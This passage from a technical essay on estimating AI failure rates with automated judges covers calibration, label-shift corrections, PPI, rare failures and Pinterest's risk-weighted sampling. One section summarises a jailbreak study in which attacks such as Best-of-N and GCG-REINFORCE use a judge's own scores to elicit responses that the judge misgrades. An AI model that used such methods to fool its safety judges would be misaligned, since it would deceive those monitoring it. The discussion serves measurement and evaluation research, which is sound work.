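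In the closest existing test, Moreo and colleagues compared a corrected threshold with a corrected average probability. On the product reviews, the squared ratio of the two average errors is 1.4, about the same as the loss of precision from a threshold in the first row of the table for the invented judge. But that test used a trained classifier and did not choose the threshold to minimize variance.

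An experiment on AI judges would need a large set of responses with both expert labels and scores, so that the true failure rate is known. In each of many random splits, the experimenter would reveal a few hundred labels and estimate the failure rate in four ways, applying both the class-distribution correction and PPI to the verdict and to the full score. The verdicts must come from the same scores, and the threshold for each estimator must minimize its estimated variance. The experimenter should use the revealed labels, with cross-fitting, to choose the thresholds and fit the calibrator, so that the results include the extra error from having more to estimate with the full score.

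Comparing the two columns would show how much precision the threshold loses, and comparing the two rows would show how much the estimator loses. Adding the labels-only estimate would show whether the judge was worth using. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking judges with "coarsening ablations", which remove detail from the score and measure the effect on precision. Such a check could include the three-grade version, which according to theory would do almost as well as the full score.

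The experiment needs many splits because the expected effect is small. For the invented judge with PPI, the threshold raises the variance by about 9%. If the splits behave like independent samples, the estimated increase would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 50 splits, nearly as large as the effect, and about 2 points with 1,000 splits.

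## What must stay the same between labelled and target data

The precision figures above assume that the labelled responses are representative of the target sample. Evaluators often have labels only from an earlier model or month, and any method that reuses them relies on something about the judge staying the same.

The Rogan–Gladen correction and mixture fits assume label shift, which means the failure rate can differ between the labelled and target data, but the score distributions for failures and for non-failures must stay the same. Reusing a calibration from the labelled data assumes that the chance of failure at each score stays the same, which is called stable calibration.

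### Why both can't hold when the failure rate changes

With π for the failure rate and f₁ and f₀ for the two class score distributions, the odds that a response with score s is a failure are

odds at score s = [π / (1 − π)] × [f₁(s) / f₀(s)]

Under label shift, the second factor is fixed, so a change in the failure rate multiplies the odds of failure at every score by the same number. If the rate rises from 10% to 20%, the overall odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. For the invented judge, this raises the chance of failure at a score of 4 from 29% to 48%, so the old calibration is wrong.

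Multiplying the odds changes them unless they are zero or infinite, so both assumptions can hold when the failure rate changes only if failures and acceptable responses never share a score. In that case, a well-placed threshold would be the only correction needed.

### If the failure rate doubles

Suppose label shift holds and the failure rate in the invented judge's target sample is now 20%. The shares of responses scoring 1 to 5 become 0.41, 0.22, 0.15, 0.124 and 0.096. The table shows what each method would estimate with unlimited data if its labels came from the old population, where the failure rate was 10%.

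| Method | What has to stay the same | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | The failure rate | 10.0% |
| Calibrated verdict, "4 or more" | The chance of failure among flagged and among unflagged responses | 12.4% |
| Calibrated full score | The chance of failure at each score | 13.2% |
| PPI with verdicts, "4 or more" | The average difference between label and verdict | 16.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen at any threshold, or a mixture | The class score distributions | 20.0% |

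The old calibration gives too low an estimate because it captures only part of the increase in failures. It assigns failures an average probability of 0.384 and acceptable responses an average of 0.068. Replacing ten acceptable responses in every hundred with failures raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points, but raises the estimate by only 10 × (0.384 − 0.068), or 3.2 points. The difference between the two averages, 0.32, equals the share of label variation that the calibrated score explains. A weaker judge's score would explain less, so the estimate from a reused calibration would stay even closer to the old failure rate.

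Landesberg and Narayan saw this with real judge scores. In their Chatbot Arena comparison, people preferred the first answer in about 51% of the test pairs. When people preferred the first answer in only 30% of the labelled pairs, the calibrated estimate was too low by 0.14, and when they preferred it in 70%, the estimate was too high by 0.14. In both cases, calibration moved the estimate only about a quarter to a third of the way from the labelled share to the true one. The Rogan–Gladen correction's average bias stayed below 0.007 throughout. Landesberg and Narayan, who favour calibration, call this "a genuine advantage" of the correction.

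Lee and colleagues got the same result in a simulation. They kept accuracy at 50% in the target data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. PPI and calibrated verdicts were biased whenever the two accuracies differed, but the Rogan–Gladen correction was not.

Both tests changed the mix of the two classes but not the judge's behaviour within each class, so label shift held by design. They show how much a changed failure rate harms a reused calibration, but not whether real changes between models look like label shift. The same caveat applies to much of the evidence for mixtures and sweeps. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, notes that quantification research has mostly studied label shift and paid little attention to the alternative.

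### If the calibration is stable instead

Now suppose each score implies the same chance of failure as before, but the target responses score higher overall, with shares of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 for scores 1 to 5. Averaging the old probabilities over these shares gives the true failure rate, 14.7%, while the estimates from corrected verdicts are all too high.

| Threshold | Flagged share | Corrected rate |
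|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.10 | 21% |
| 4 or more | 0.25 | 25% |
| 3 or more | 0.45 | 33% |
| 2 or more | 0.70 | 44% |

The correction fails because acceptable responses now score higher too. At "4 or more", the judge flags 16% of them instead of 10%. The correction still subtracts only 10%, so it counts the extra false alarms as failures. Dividing by a J of 0.60 then enlarges the error.

Wu and Resnick (2024) describe the general pattern in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. Methods that assume label shift amplify any change in the scores and can push the estimate to 0% or 100%, whereas methods that assume stable calibration damp the change and can only give estimates within a limited range. For the invented judge, the old calibration could only give failure rates between 1.1% and 69%, whatever the target scores were. Wu and Resnick also find that a more accurate classifier makes both kinds of method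 less sensitive to a wrong assumption.

Stable calibration is the right assumption if the change comes from selecting responses by their score. Suppose a developer blocks every response that scores 5. The remaining responses have a failure rate of 6.4%, and the old calibration gives exactly that figure. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 1.4% with a threshold of "4 or more" and −5.3% with "5 only". Pinterest's filter also selected by score, removing items with high classifier scores.

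### The argument for label shift

Lee and colleagues argue that label shift is the natural assumption for AI judges because the failure rate depends on the dataset, while the judge's error rates depend on the judge. Using the same judge and prompt on both samples should therefore give the same error rates. The failure rate is likely to differ. Expert labels are expensive, so teams collect them in advance, often choosing responses that reveal the judge's mistakes. Target responses arrive later, in batches that may each have a different failure rate.

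The weak step is the one from the same judge to the same error rates. A judge reads the response, not the expert's label. Wu and Resnick's derivation makes this explicit. The chance that a failure gets a given score is a sum over all possible texts:

P(score | failure) = Σ P(score | text) × P(text | failure)

Using the same judge keeps only the first factor constant. The second factor describes what failures look like, and it can change with the model, the prompts or the attack. The same formula applies to acceptable responses. Label shift therefore also requires the new model to fail in the same ways as the old one and to write the same kinds of acceptable responses.

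Wu and Resnick link the choice of assumption to whether the label influences the text or the text influences the label. A reviewer's opinion of a product shapes the text of the review. If the share of satisfied customers changes, satisfied customers may still write the same kinds of reviews, so label shift is plausible. Whether other people find a review helpful depends on its text, so for helpfulness labels it is more plausible that a given text keeps the same chance of being helpful.

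Expert grading of AI responses resembles the second case, because the expert reads a finished response and applies a standard to it. If that standard doesn't change, any particular text has the same chance of counting as a failure in both samples, a condition called covariate shift.

Even under covariate shift, calibration can change, because many different texts get the same score. Suppose half of the responses that score 4 are blunt and half are hedged, and that 50% of the blunt ones and 9% of the hedged ones are failures. The failure rate at this score is then 29.5%. If a new model hedges more, so that 80% of its responses that score 4 are hedged, the rate falls to 17.2%, although no individual text has become more or less likely to be a failure.

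*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proves that if label shift holds for the full responses, it also holds for any score or verdict computed from them. Covariate shift generally carries over only if the score retains everything in the response that helps predict the label, which AI-judge scores rarely do. For example, Landesberg and Narayan ranked systems more accurately when their calibrator used response length as well as the judge score.

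Thresholding the score loses still more information. In the stable-calibration example, the true failure rate is 14.7%, but an evaluator who reused calibrated verdicts instead of the full score would estimate between 12.5% and 13.6%, depending on the threshold. The full score is therefore worth keeping even if it doesn't reduce variance.

Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, analyses an assumption between these two, called sparse joint shift. The failure rate and a few features of the data can change together, but the distribution of the other features stays the same given those few features and whether the response failed. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest letting the judge's error rates depend on factors such as response length. The evaluator would then estimate separate error rates for, say, short and long responses, which requires more labels.

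### How attacks and models change the judge's errors

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers direct evidence on whether a judge's error rates carry over. The study used five methods to get harmful output from four open-weight models, with 100 requests from HarmBench. People labelled 6,642 of the responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), where 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then compared four safety judges with these labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

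When the requests were sent undisguised, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of Gemma 27B's. For another judge, JailJudge, the area under the ROC curve on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48, no better than guessing, to 0.64, depending on the attack. No single pair of error rates would fit all these cases, and since the whole ROC curve changes, choosing another threshold wouldn't help.

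The figures overstate how bad the judges are in ordinary use. Before human labelling, the team kept only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which any judge would get right, and left many responses that look harmful but aren't. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled responses as harmful. The differences between models and attacks are more relevant to label shift, but they are imprecise. The balanced subset had 2,746 responses, or about 137 for each combination of model and attack, so a 13-point gap in accuracy is only about twice its standard error. The filter may also have selected different kinds of responses for different attacks. Even so, the differences are a serious warning for anyone who plans to reuse error rates across attacks.

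Some attacks also use a judge, which can break one or both assumptions. Best-of-N generates many responses to a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. If the evaluator uses the same judge, the attack selects high-scoring acceptable responses along with high-scoring failures. The false-positive rate rises and label shift fails, but responses with a given score can still have roughly the same chance of being failures, as with the developer's filter. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's feedback to search for text that draws out high-scoring responses. This can produce a new kind of response that the judge scores wrongly, in which case neither assumption holds. JailJudge had its lowest area under the curve, 0.48, on this attack.

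### Milder failures

Failures can also become milder. On the scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a response that gives some of the requested information with many disclaimers counts as a failure, just as full compliance does. If a developer trains a model to stop complying fully, partial compliance may make up most of the failures that remain. A judge would probably score these lower than full compliance.

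Suppose the invented judge now gives scores 1 to 5 to 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15% of failures, where the old shares were 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%. Acceptable responses score as before, and the failure rate is still 10%. The corrected rate at each threshold becomes

corrected rate = π × (new sensitivity − FPR) / (old sensitivity − FPR)

where FPR is the false-positive rate.

| Threshold | Old sensitivity | New sensitivity | Corrected rate |
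|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3.4% |
| 4 or more | 0.70 | 0.40 | 5.0% |
| 3 or more | 0.85 | 0.70 | 7.5% |
| 2 or more | 0.95 | 0.90 | 8.9% |

At "5 only", the developer would appear to have cut the failure rate by two thirds when it had not fallen. A mixture fitted by maximum likelihood does little better, at 4.3%, because it relies heavily on the highest score. The strict thresholds that give the lowest variance when failures are rare therefore underestimate the failure rate most when failures become milder.

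The old calibration gives 8.3%, which is closer to the truth, but partly by luck. A reused calibration keeps estimates near the old failure rate, and in this example the rate hasn't changed.

### Checks that need no new labels

In the stable-calibration example, an evaluator who used only the threshold "4 or more" would have reported 25% and seen no sign that the label-shift assumption had failed. Estimates corrected at different thresholds should agree under label shift, but here the four thresholds give estimates from 21% to 44%.

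The estimates can disagree even when label shift holds, though. In the Median Sweep example, noise in 200 labels spread the four estimates from 7.2% to 15.3%. The chi-squared test of the mixture's fit allows for this noise. In the stable-calibration example with 2,000 target responses, the test statistic would be about 91, far above the cut-off of 7.8, if the class score distributions were known exactly. The test would detect the poor fit only a little more than half the time with 100 labels per class, but almost always with 500.

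The milder failures are much harder to detect. Even if the class distributions were known exactly, the test would detect them only about half the time. With 100 labels per class, it would reject barely more often than by chance.

A good fit also doesn't prove that label shift holds. In the example with a 20% failure rate, the target scores fit the mixture perfectly and all four thresholds agree. But if calibration were stable instead, the same scores would imply a failure rate of 13.2%. Scoring more target responses can't show which rate is right, since both assumptions predict the same scores.

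For the same reason, a rise in judge scores doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become worse. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) presents a test that uses predictions on unlabelled data to detect a change in a rate such as a model's accuracy. The test's guarantee against false alarms about that rate depends on label shift, under which the scores can change only if the rate changes. If a new writing style instead raises the invented judge's false-positive rate at "4 or more" from 10% to 12%, the corrected failure rate rises by three percentage points even though the true rate is the same.

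Stable calibration is even harder to check from scores alone, because almost any distribution of target scores is compatible with it. The evaluator can at least look for target scores outside the range of the labelled ones, where the calibrator has to extrapolate. Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning sign when more than 5% of target scores fall outside that range.

### The mean-residual test

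To test a reused calibration properly, the evaluator needs some labels from the target sample. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 for each model. If the calibration gives the right average for a model, the mean residual on these labels should be zero apart from sampling error.

In a benchmark of five systems, the judge was calibrated on responses from Llama 3.3 70B, and the calibration was tested on the other four. Three passed: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fourth, which gave deliberately unhelpful answers, had a mean residual of −0.31, so the calibrated scores overstated its quality on average by almost a third of the scale from 0 to 1.

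This shows that the test can detect a large failure, but an intentionally bad system is an easy case. The three that passed were all Llama models, so their results are little evidence of whether a calibration carries over to another developer's model. A more realistic failure appeared in the programming tests, where GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs on average even after calibration, with a mean residual of −0.065.

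The test can easily miss errors that matter for a failure rate. When the invented judge's failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, the old calibration gives an estimate 6.8 points too low. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would detect this error about 33% of the time with 50 new labels, 58% with 100 and 86% with 200.

Errors can also cancel. A calibration that overestimates at low scores and underestimates at high ones can have a mean residual of zero, as can one that overestimates for one topic and underestimates for another. In the second case, the overall failure rate is right but the rate for each topic is wrong. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals within each tenth of the score distribution, which leaves even fewer labels for each check. Passing the test also applies only to the responses the evaluator sampled, so they recommend repeating it over time.

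Testing the Rogan–Gladen correction by remeasuring sensitivity is harder, because sensitivity is measured only on failures. At a failure rate of 10%, 100 random labels would include about ten failures, so the new estimate would have a standard error of around 14 percentage points. It's easier to compare the corrected rate with the share of failures among the new labels.

### Using the new labels directly

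Landesberg and Narayan recommend that, if a system fails the test, evaluators either recalibrate with new labels or decline to report an absolute level. They mention adding the mean residual to the estimate but advise against doing so by default, because it corrects only the average. But a failure rate is itself an average, so that correction is enough for estimating it. In the example, the old calibration gives 13.2% and the mean residual averages 6.8 points, which together give the true 20%.

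This sum is PPI with the old calibrator as the predictor, so it is unbiased even if the calibration has changed, provided the new labels are chosen at random. The evaluator therefore does not need to test the calibration first. Correcting the estimate only when such a test fails would leave undetected errors in place. With 200 new labels and 2,000 target responses, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the new labels alone.

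The main reply to Lee and colleagues' case for label shift is that fresh random labels from the target sample make both assumptions unnecessary. An out-of-date calibration then only reduces precision. Their argument still matters when new labels are unavailable or when an evaluator has too many models to label each one separately. Reporting both the corrected rate and the reused calibration's estimate would then at least show how much the result depends on which one is used. For the target scores in the first example, these would be 20% and 13.2%.

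## Coarse scores and rare failures

Keeping the full score helps only if it separates responses that would get the same verdict. Ratings often do this poorly, because judges tend to reuse a handful of numbers. Token probabilities can take many more values, but most lie very close to 0 or 1.

### Probabilities near 0 and 1

Gulati and Wunder had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters judge their own answers to maths problems from the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, 68% to 96% of the judge's probabilities were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98.

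Exact ties were much less common. Gemma 3 gave 144 different probabilities for 1,319 GSM8K answers, and its largest tied group had 64 answers. Llama 3.1 gave 1,686 different probabilities for 4,466 MATH answers. Rounding to two decimal places would erase most of these differences, so an evaluator should save the logits or log probabilities. For a mixture fit, equal-width bins would put nearly all responses in the first and last bins, which is another reason to give each bin the same number of labelled responses.

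In all six tests, the probability ranked answers much better than the yes-or-no verdict did. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the area under the ROC curve was 0.873 for the probability and 0.582 for the verdict. Most of this gap probably comes from a badly placed threshold rather than from using a threshold at all. The area for a verdict is (1 + J)/2, so Qwen2.5's verdict had a J of only 0.16. If the scores of both classes followed normal curves with the same spread, the best threshold on a curve with an area of 0.873 would have a J of about 0.58. Even an evaluator who plans to use verdicts should get the probabilities if possible, so that the threshold can be moved.

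### What programming interfaces return

A list of the 20 most likely tokens leaves out some of the probability. To see whether this matters, Gulati and Wunder discarded all other tokens and recalculated the scores, using 0.5 when neither "yes" nor "no" was on the list. That happened for at most 7 of 4,883 answers, and the area under the ROC curve never changed by more than 0.0001. The missing probability is negligible for a yes-or-no question, at least with these small open models. It could matter more for ratings from 0 to 100, because the list can include only a fifth of them.

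Only some providers and models return token probabilities, so evaluators should check before designing a study around them. If a judge reasons before answering, the probability of its verdict depends on the reasoning it has just written and will often be close to 0 or 1. Without useful token probabilities, an evaluator can ask for a rating, or run the judge several times and use the share of runs that flag the response. Ten runs allow 11 different scores but cost ten times as much as one run.

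### The most likely rating and the expected rating

An AI judge usually returns a single rating, typically the most likely one. If the judge's token probabilities are available, the evaluator can instead average the possible ratings, weighted by probability. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 2. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the expected ratings are 4.4 and 3.2.

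In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested expected ratings against the same judge's choices between two responses shown side by side. They counted a conflict if the response with the higher rating didn't win, or if the judge preferred one of two responses with equal ratings. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 23.3% of pairs conflicted under ordinary five-point ratings and 14.9% under their method.

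The expected rating may not account for all of the improvement in consistency. The method also asks the judge to rate on a finer scale, such as 100 points, and converts the result back to a five-point scale. Finer scores produce fewer ties, which almost automatically removes one kind of conflict. A judge can also be consistent and still be wrong, so the result is only weak evidence that expected ratings would give a more precise failure rate. An evaluator can test this directly by checking which version of the score explains more of the variation in the expert labels.

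Anyone who copies the scoring method in *TrustJudge* should divide each probability by the sum of the probabilities. The paper's formula exponentiates the probabilities first, although the accompanying text describes logits. Taken literally, the formula would give a response a score of 3.5 on a five-point scale even if the judge were certain that it deserved a 5.

### Overfitted calibrators

Coarse scores can also cause trouble for calibration. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined the votes of between 38 and 174 judges into one probability per pair of responses, then compared several calibrators on four benchmarks. Li concludes that isotonic regression overfits when the scores take few distinct values, and recommends beta calibration instead:

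probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a log p + b log(1 − p) + c)))

Here p is the uncalibrated probability. Platt scaling is the special case where b = −a. Li adds a penalty that pulls the curve towards one that leaves p unchanged, and suggests ordinary Platt scaling as a fallback when labels are scarce.

The evidence for this advice is hard to interpret. Isotonic regression had a log loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks, which Li attributes to memorisation. But Li limited all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so 0.001 is the lowest possible loss, and a calibrator that had memorised noise should do badly on new pairs. The recommended calibrator also raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 74% to 100%, which is surprising because it barely changed the order of the scores. One possible explanation is that nearly all the labels were the same, for instance because the data always listed the better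 response first. Any flexible calibrator could then score almost perfectly by predicting a constant. The loss reported for Platt scaling on JudgeBench is also inconsistent, at 0.012 in one comparison and 1.23 in another.

Having few distinct scores should limit overfitting, because isotonic regression on a five-point rating estimates at most five probabilities. The danger is having too few labels at an important score. Suppose the model rated by the invented judge fails 1% of the time and experts label 200 random responses. On average, about five of them score 5, and there is a 45% chance that none of those is a failure. The bins would then assign a score of 5 a failure probability of zero. There is also a 13% chance that the whole sample contains no failures, in which case Platt scaling has no finite solution.

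A penalty like Li's prevents such extreme fits, but it makes sense only if the uncalibrated score is already close to the true probability, which is often not true of token probabilities bunched near 0 and 1. Beta calibration also can't use a score of exactly 0 or 1, so the evaluator first has to move such scores slightly away from 0 or 1. These scores occur when only one of the two answers is on the list of 20 tokens.

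### When the judge flags nothing

A low flagged share doesn't always mean that failures are rare. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. A check that never flags anything has a J of zero, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true rate from a flagged share of zero.

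The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check flagged none of them. The check covered only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and did not use the judge's scores. The judge also scored only three categories: intent, brand voice and personalization. Of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart, 113 appeared under "brand voice". An evaluator should therefore read some of the judge's raw output before concluding from a flagged share of zero that failures are rare.

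### A failure rate of 0.1%

When failures are rare, most of the responses that even a working judge flags are acceptable. The table shows results for the invented judge at "5 only" with 2,000 target responses. Standard errors are in percentage points. The last column assumes that the evaluator knows the sensitivity but estimates the false-positive rate from 1,000 labelled acceptable responses.

| Failure rate | Failures flagged | Acceptable responses flagged | Standard error, error rates known | Standard error, false-positive rate estimated |
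|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 36 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 8 | 40 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 40 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The failure rate falls by a factor of 100, but the standard error hardly changes because it comes mostly from false alarms. At a failure rate of 0.1%, uncertainty about the false-positive rate contributes 1.2 percentage points, and the total standard error is 14 times the failure rate.

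Collecting more data reduces the standard error very slowly. Even with an unlimited target sample, reducing it to 0.05 points would take more than 500,000 labelled acceptable responses. Without the judge, labelling about 4,000 randomly chosen responses would achieve the same standard error.

PPI gains almost nothing from the judge here, because the calibrated score explains only 0.8% of the variation in the labels. With 1,000 random labels, the standard error is about 0.1 points with or without the judge. Those labels also have a 37% chance of including no failures, in which case the evaluator can only report an upper limit of about 0.3% at 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the number of labels).

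### Why a mixture fit doesn't help

A mixture fit uses all five scores, but 87% of the information about such a low failure rate comes from responses that score 5. If the score distribution of each class is known, using all five scores lowers the standard error only from 0.83 to 0.78 points.

The fit has to detect an average of 0.8 failures among about 41 responses with a score of 5. The number of acceptable responses with that score varies by chance by about 6 from one target sample to the next. If the evaluator estimates their share from 1,000 labels, the expected number is also uncertain by about 9. This uncertainty adds 1.1 points to the mixture's standard error, almost as much as the 1.2 points it adds to the correction's.

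A finer score at the top of the scale would help more. Suppose token probabilities split the scores of 5 into a confident group, with 30% of failures and 0.5% of acceptable responses, and a hesitant group, with 10% of failures and 1.5% of acceptable responses. At a failure rate of 10%, this split would add only about a tenth to the information in each response. At 0.1%, it would more than double the information and lower the standard error from 0.78 to 0.53 percentage points. The standard error would still be about five times the failure rate, and the 1,000 labels would include only about five acceptable responses from the confident group.

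Fitting a smooth curve to the acceptable scores doesn't solve the problem, because the curve's shape in the tail is mostly an assumption. Suppose a region at the top of the score range contains 20% of failures and 0.15% of acceptable responses, but the fitted curve puts only 0.05% of acceptable responses there. The failure rate estimated from that region would be 0.6%, six times the true rate of 0.1%. The curve's error of 0.1 percentage points would be nearly impossible to detect with 1,000 labels.

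### False detections at Pinterest

Pinterest faces this problem when it measures how often users see content that violates its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples content every day and has a language model label it. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model catches 90% of those views but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections are false and the measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true one.

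When violations are rare, missed violations matter much less than false alarms. At a sensitivity of 90%, misses lower the measured rate by 10% of the true rate, however rare violations are. The relative error from false alarms is roughly the false-positive rate divided by the true rate, so it grows without limit as violations become rarer. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts for a low false-positive rate while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

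The company normally reports the uncorrected rate, but as a rule of thumb it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. At a measured rate of 0.1%, the evaluator would need to know whether the false-positive rate is above 0.01%. Ruling that out with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 labelled acceptable items with no false alarms.

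A standard test set can't supply this number. On Pinterest's test set for one policy, a majority vote of three language-model labels had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points below a single human reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. If that rate applied to ordinary content, false positives would far outnumber real cases at a true rate of 0.1%. It may not apply, because the test set probably contains many borderline cases. Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating the error rates on items drawn in the same way as the daily sample instead.

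### Using scores to choose what to label

A judge that can't estimate a very low failure rate can still help experts choose which responses to label. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 2% of the responses that the invented judge scores 5 are failures, 20 times the overall rate. Suppose experts can label 1,000 responses from a very large target sample. With one bin per score, as before, the best plan is to label between 210 and 225 responses for each score from 1 to 4 and about 125 with a score of 5.

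Using the judge's scores to choose which cases to label would lower the standard error from 0.10 to 0.07 points, as much as doubling the number of random labels would. The labels would include 3.6 failures on average instead of one. If the evaluator labeled cases at random and used the same scores only to adjust the estimate, the variance would fall by less than 1%.

Pinterest uses a continuous version of this idea. Its existing safety models give each item a risk score, and the chance of drawing the item is proportional to

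weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

In production, ν and γ are both 1, so an item with twice the score has about twice the chance. The small constant ε gives items with very low scores some chance too. With C for an item's views, Y for its label (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) and p for its probability of being drawn, the estimated share of views is

estimate = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

where both sums run over the sampled items. For AI responses that all count equally, C is 1. Dividing by p removes the effect of the uneven sampling, so an item with a tenth of the usual chance counts ten times as much. Apart from a small bias common to ratio estimates, the result is right on average even if the scores are poor, because the formula uses only the known sampling probabilities and the labels.

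Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Compared with sampling by views alone, a γ of 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval about 46% narrower. Getting the same precision without the scores would take more than three times as many labels.

Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. A γ of 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but a γ of 4 made it 2.9 times as wide as it was with a γ of 1. With a γ of 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but a few low-scoring items had such large weights that they dominated the estimate. The same can happen in the plan for the invented judge, where a single labelled failure with a score of 1 would add 0.22 points to the estimate, more than twice the true rate. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest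 γ that finds enough violations.

They also degraded the scores while keeping the sampling formula the same. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average, but the interval became 27% wider with moderately degraded scores and 63% wider with severely degraded ones. Even the worst case was slightly more precise than sampling by views alone. A score used this way doesn't need stable error rates or calibration.

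Most AI judges would probably produce smaller gains than the simulation did. Before they were degraded, the simulated scores separated violations from other content almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99. In Gulati and Wunder's tests, the 5% of answers that the judge rated worst contained between 8% and 31% of all errors, so errors were 1.6 to 6.2 times as common there as overall. In production, Pinterest's sampling increased the share of labelled violations by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy, but those labels came from the language model and could include false detections.

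Choosing items by score doesn't correct wrong labels. If the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items, dividing by the selection probability p means those false alarms inflate the estimate as much, on average, as they would under uniform sampling. A false alarm on a low-scoring item distorts the estimate most because its weight is large. However, experts can check every flagged item when there are few of them. In the simulation, 10,000 labels with a γ of 1 would include about 190 violations. Checking every flagged item would remove the false alarms and leave only the missed violations, which have a limited relative effect on the estimate.

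When an alert signals an unusual change, Pinterest sends the most influential detections to experts, and it treats an increase as suspect until they have checked those detections. If experts mainly check increases, they remove false alarms from the high estimates but not from the others, which biases the trend downwards. Checking the same share of detections every day would avoid this bias.
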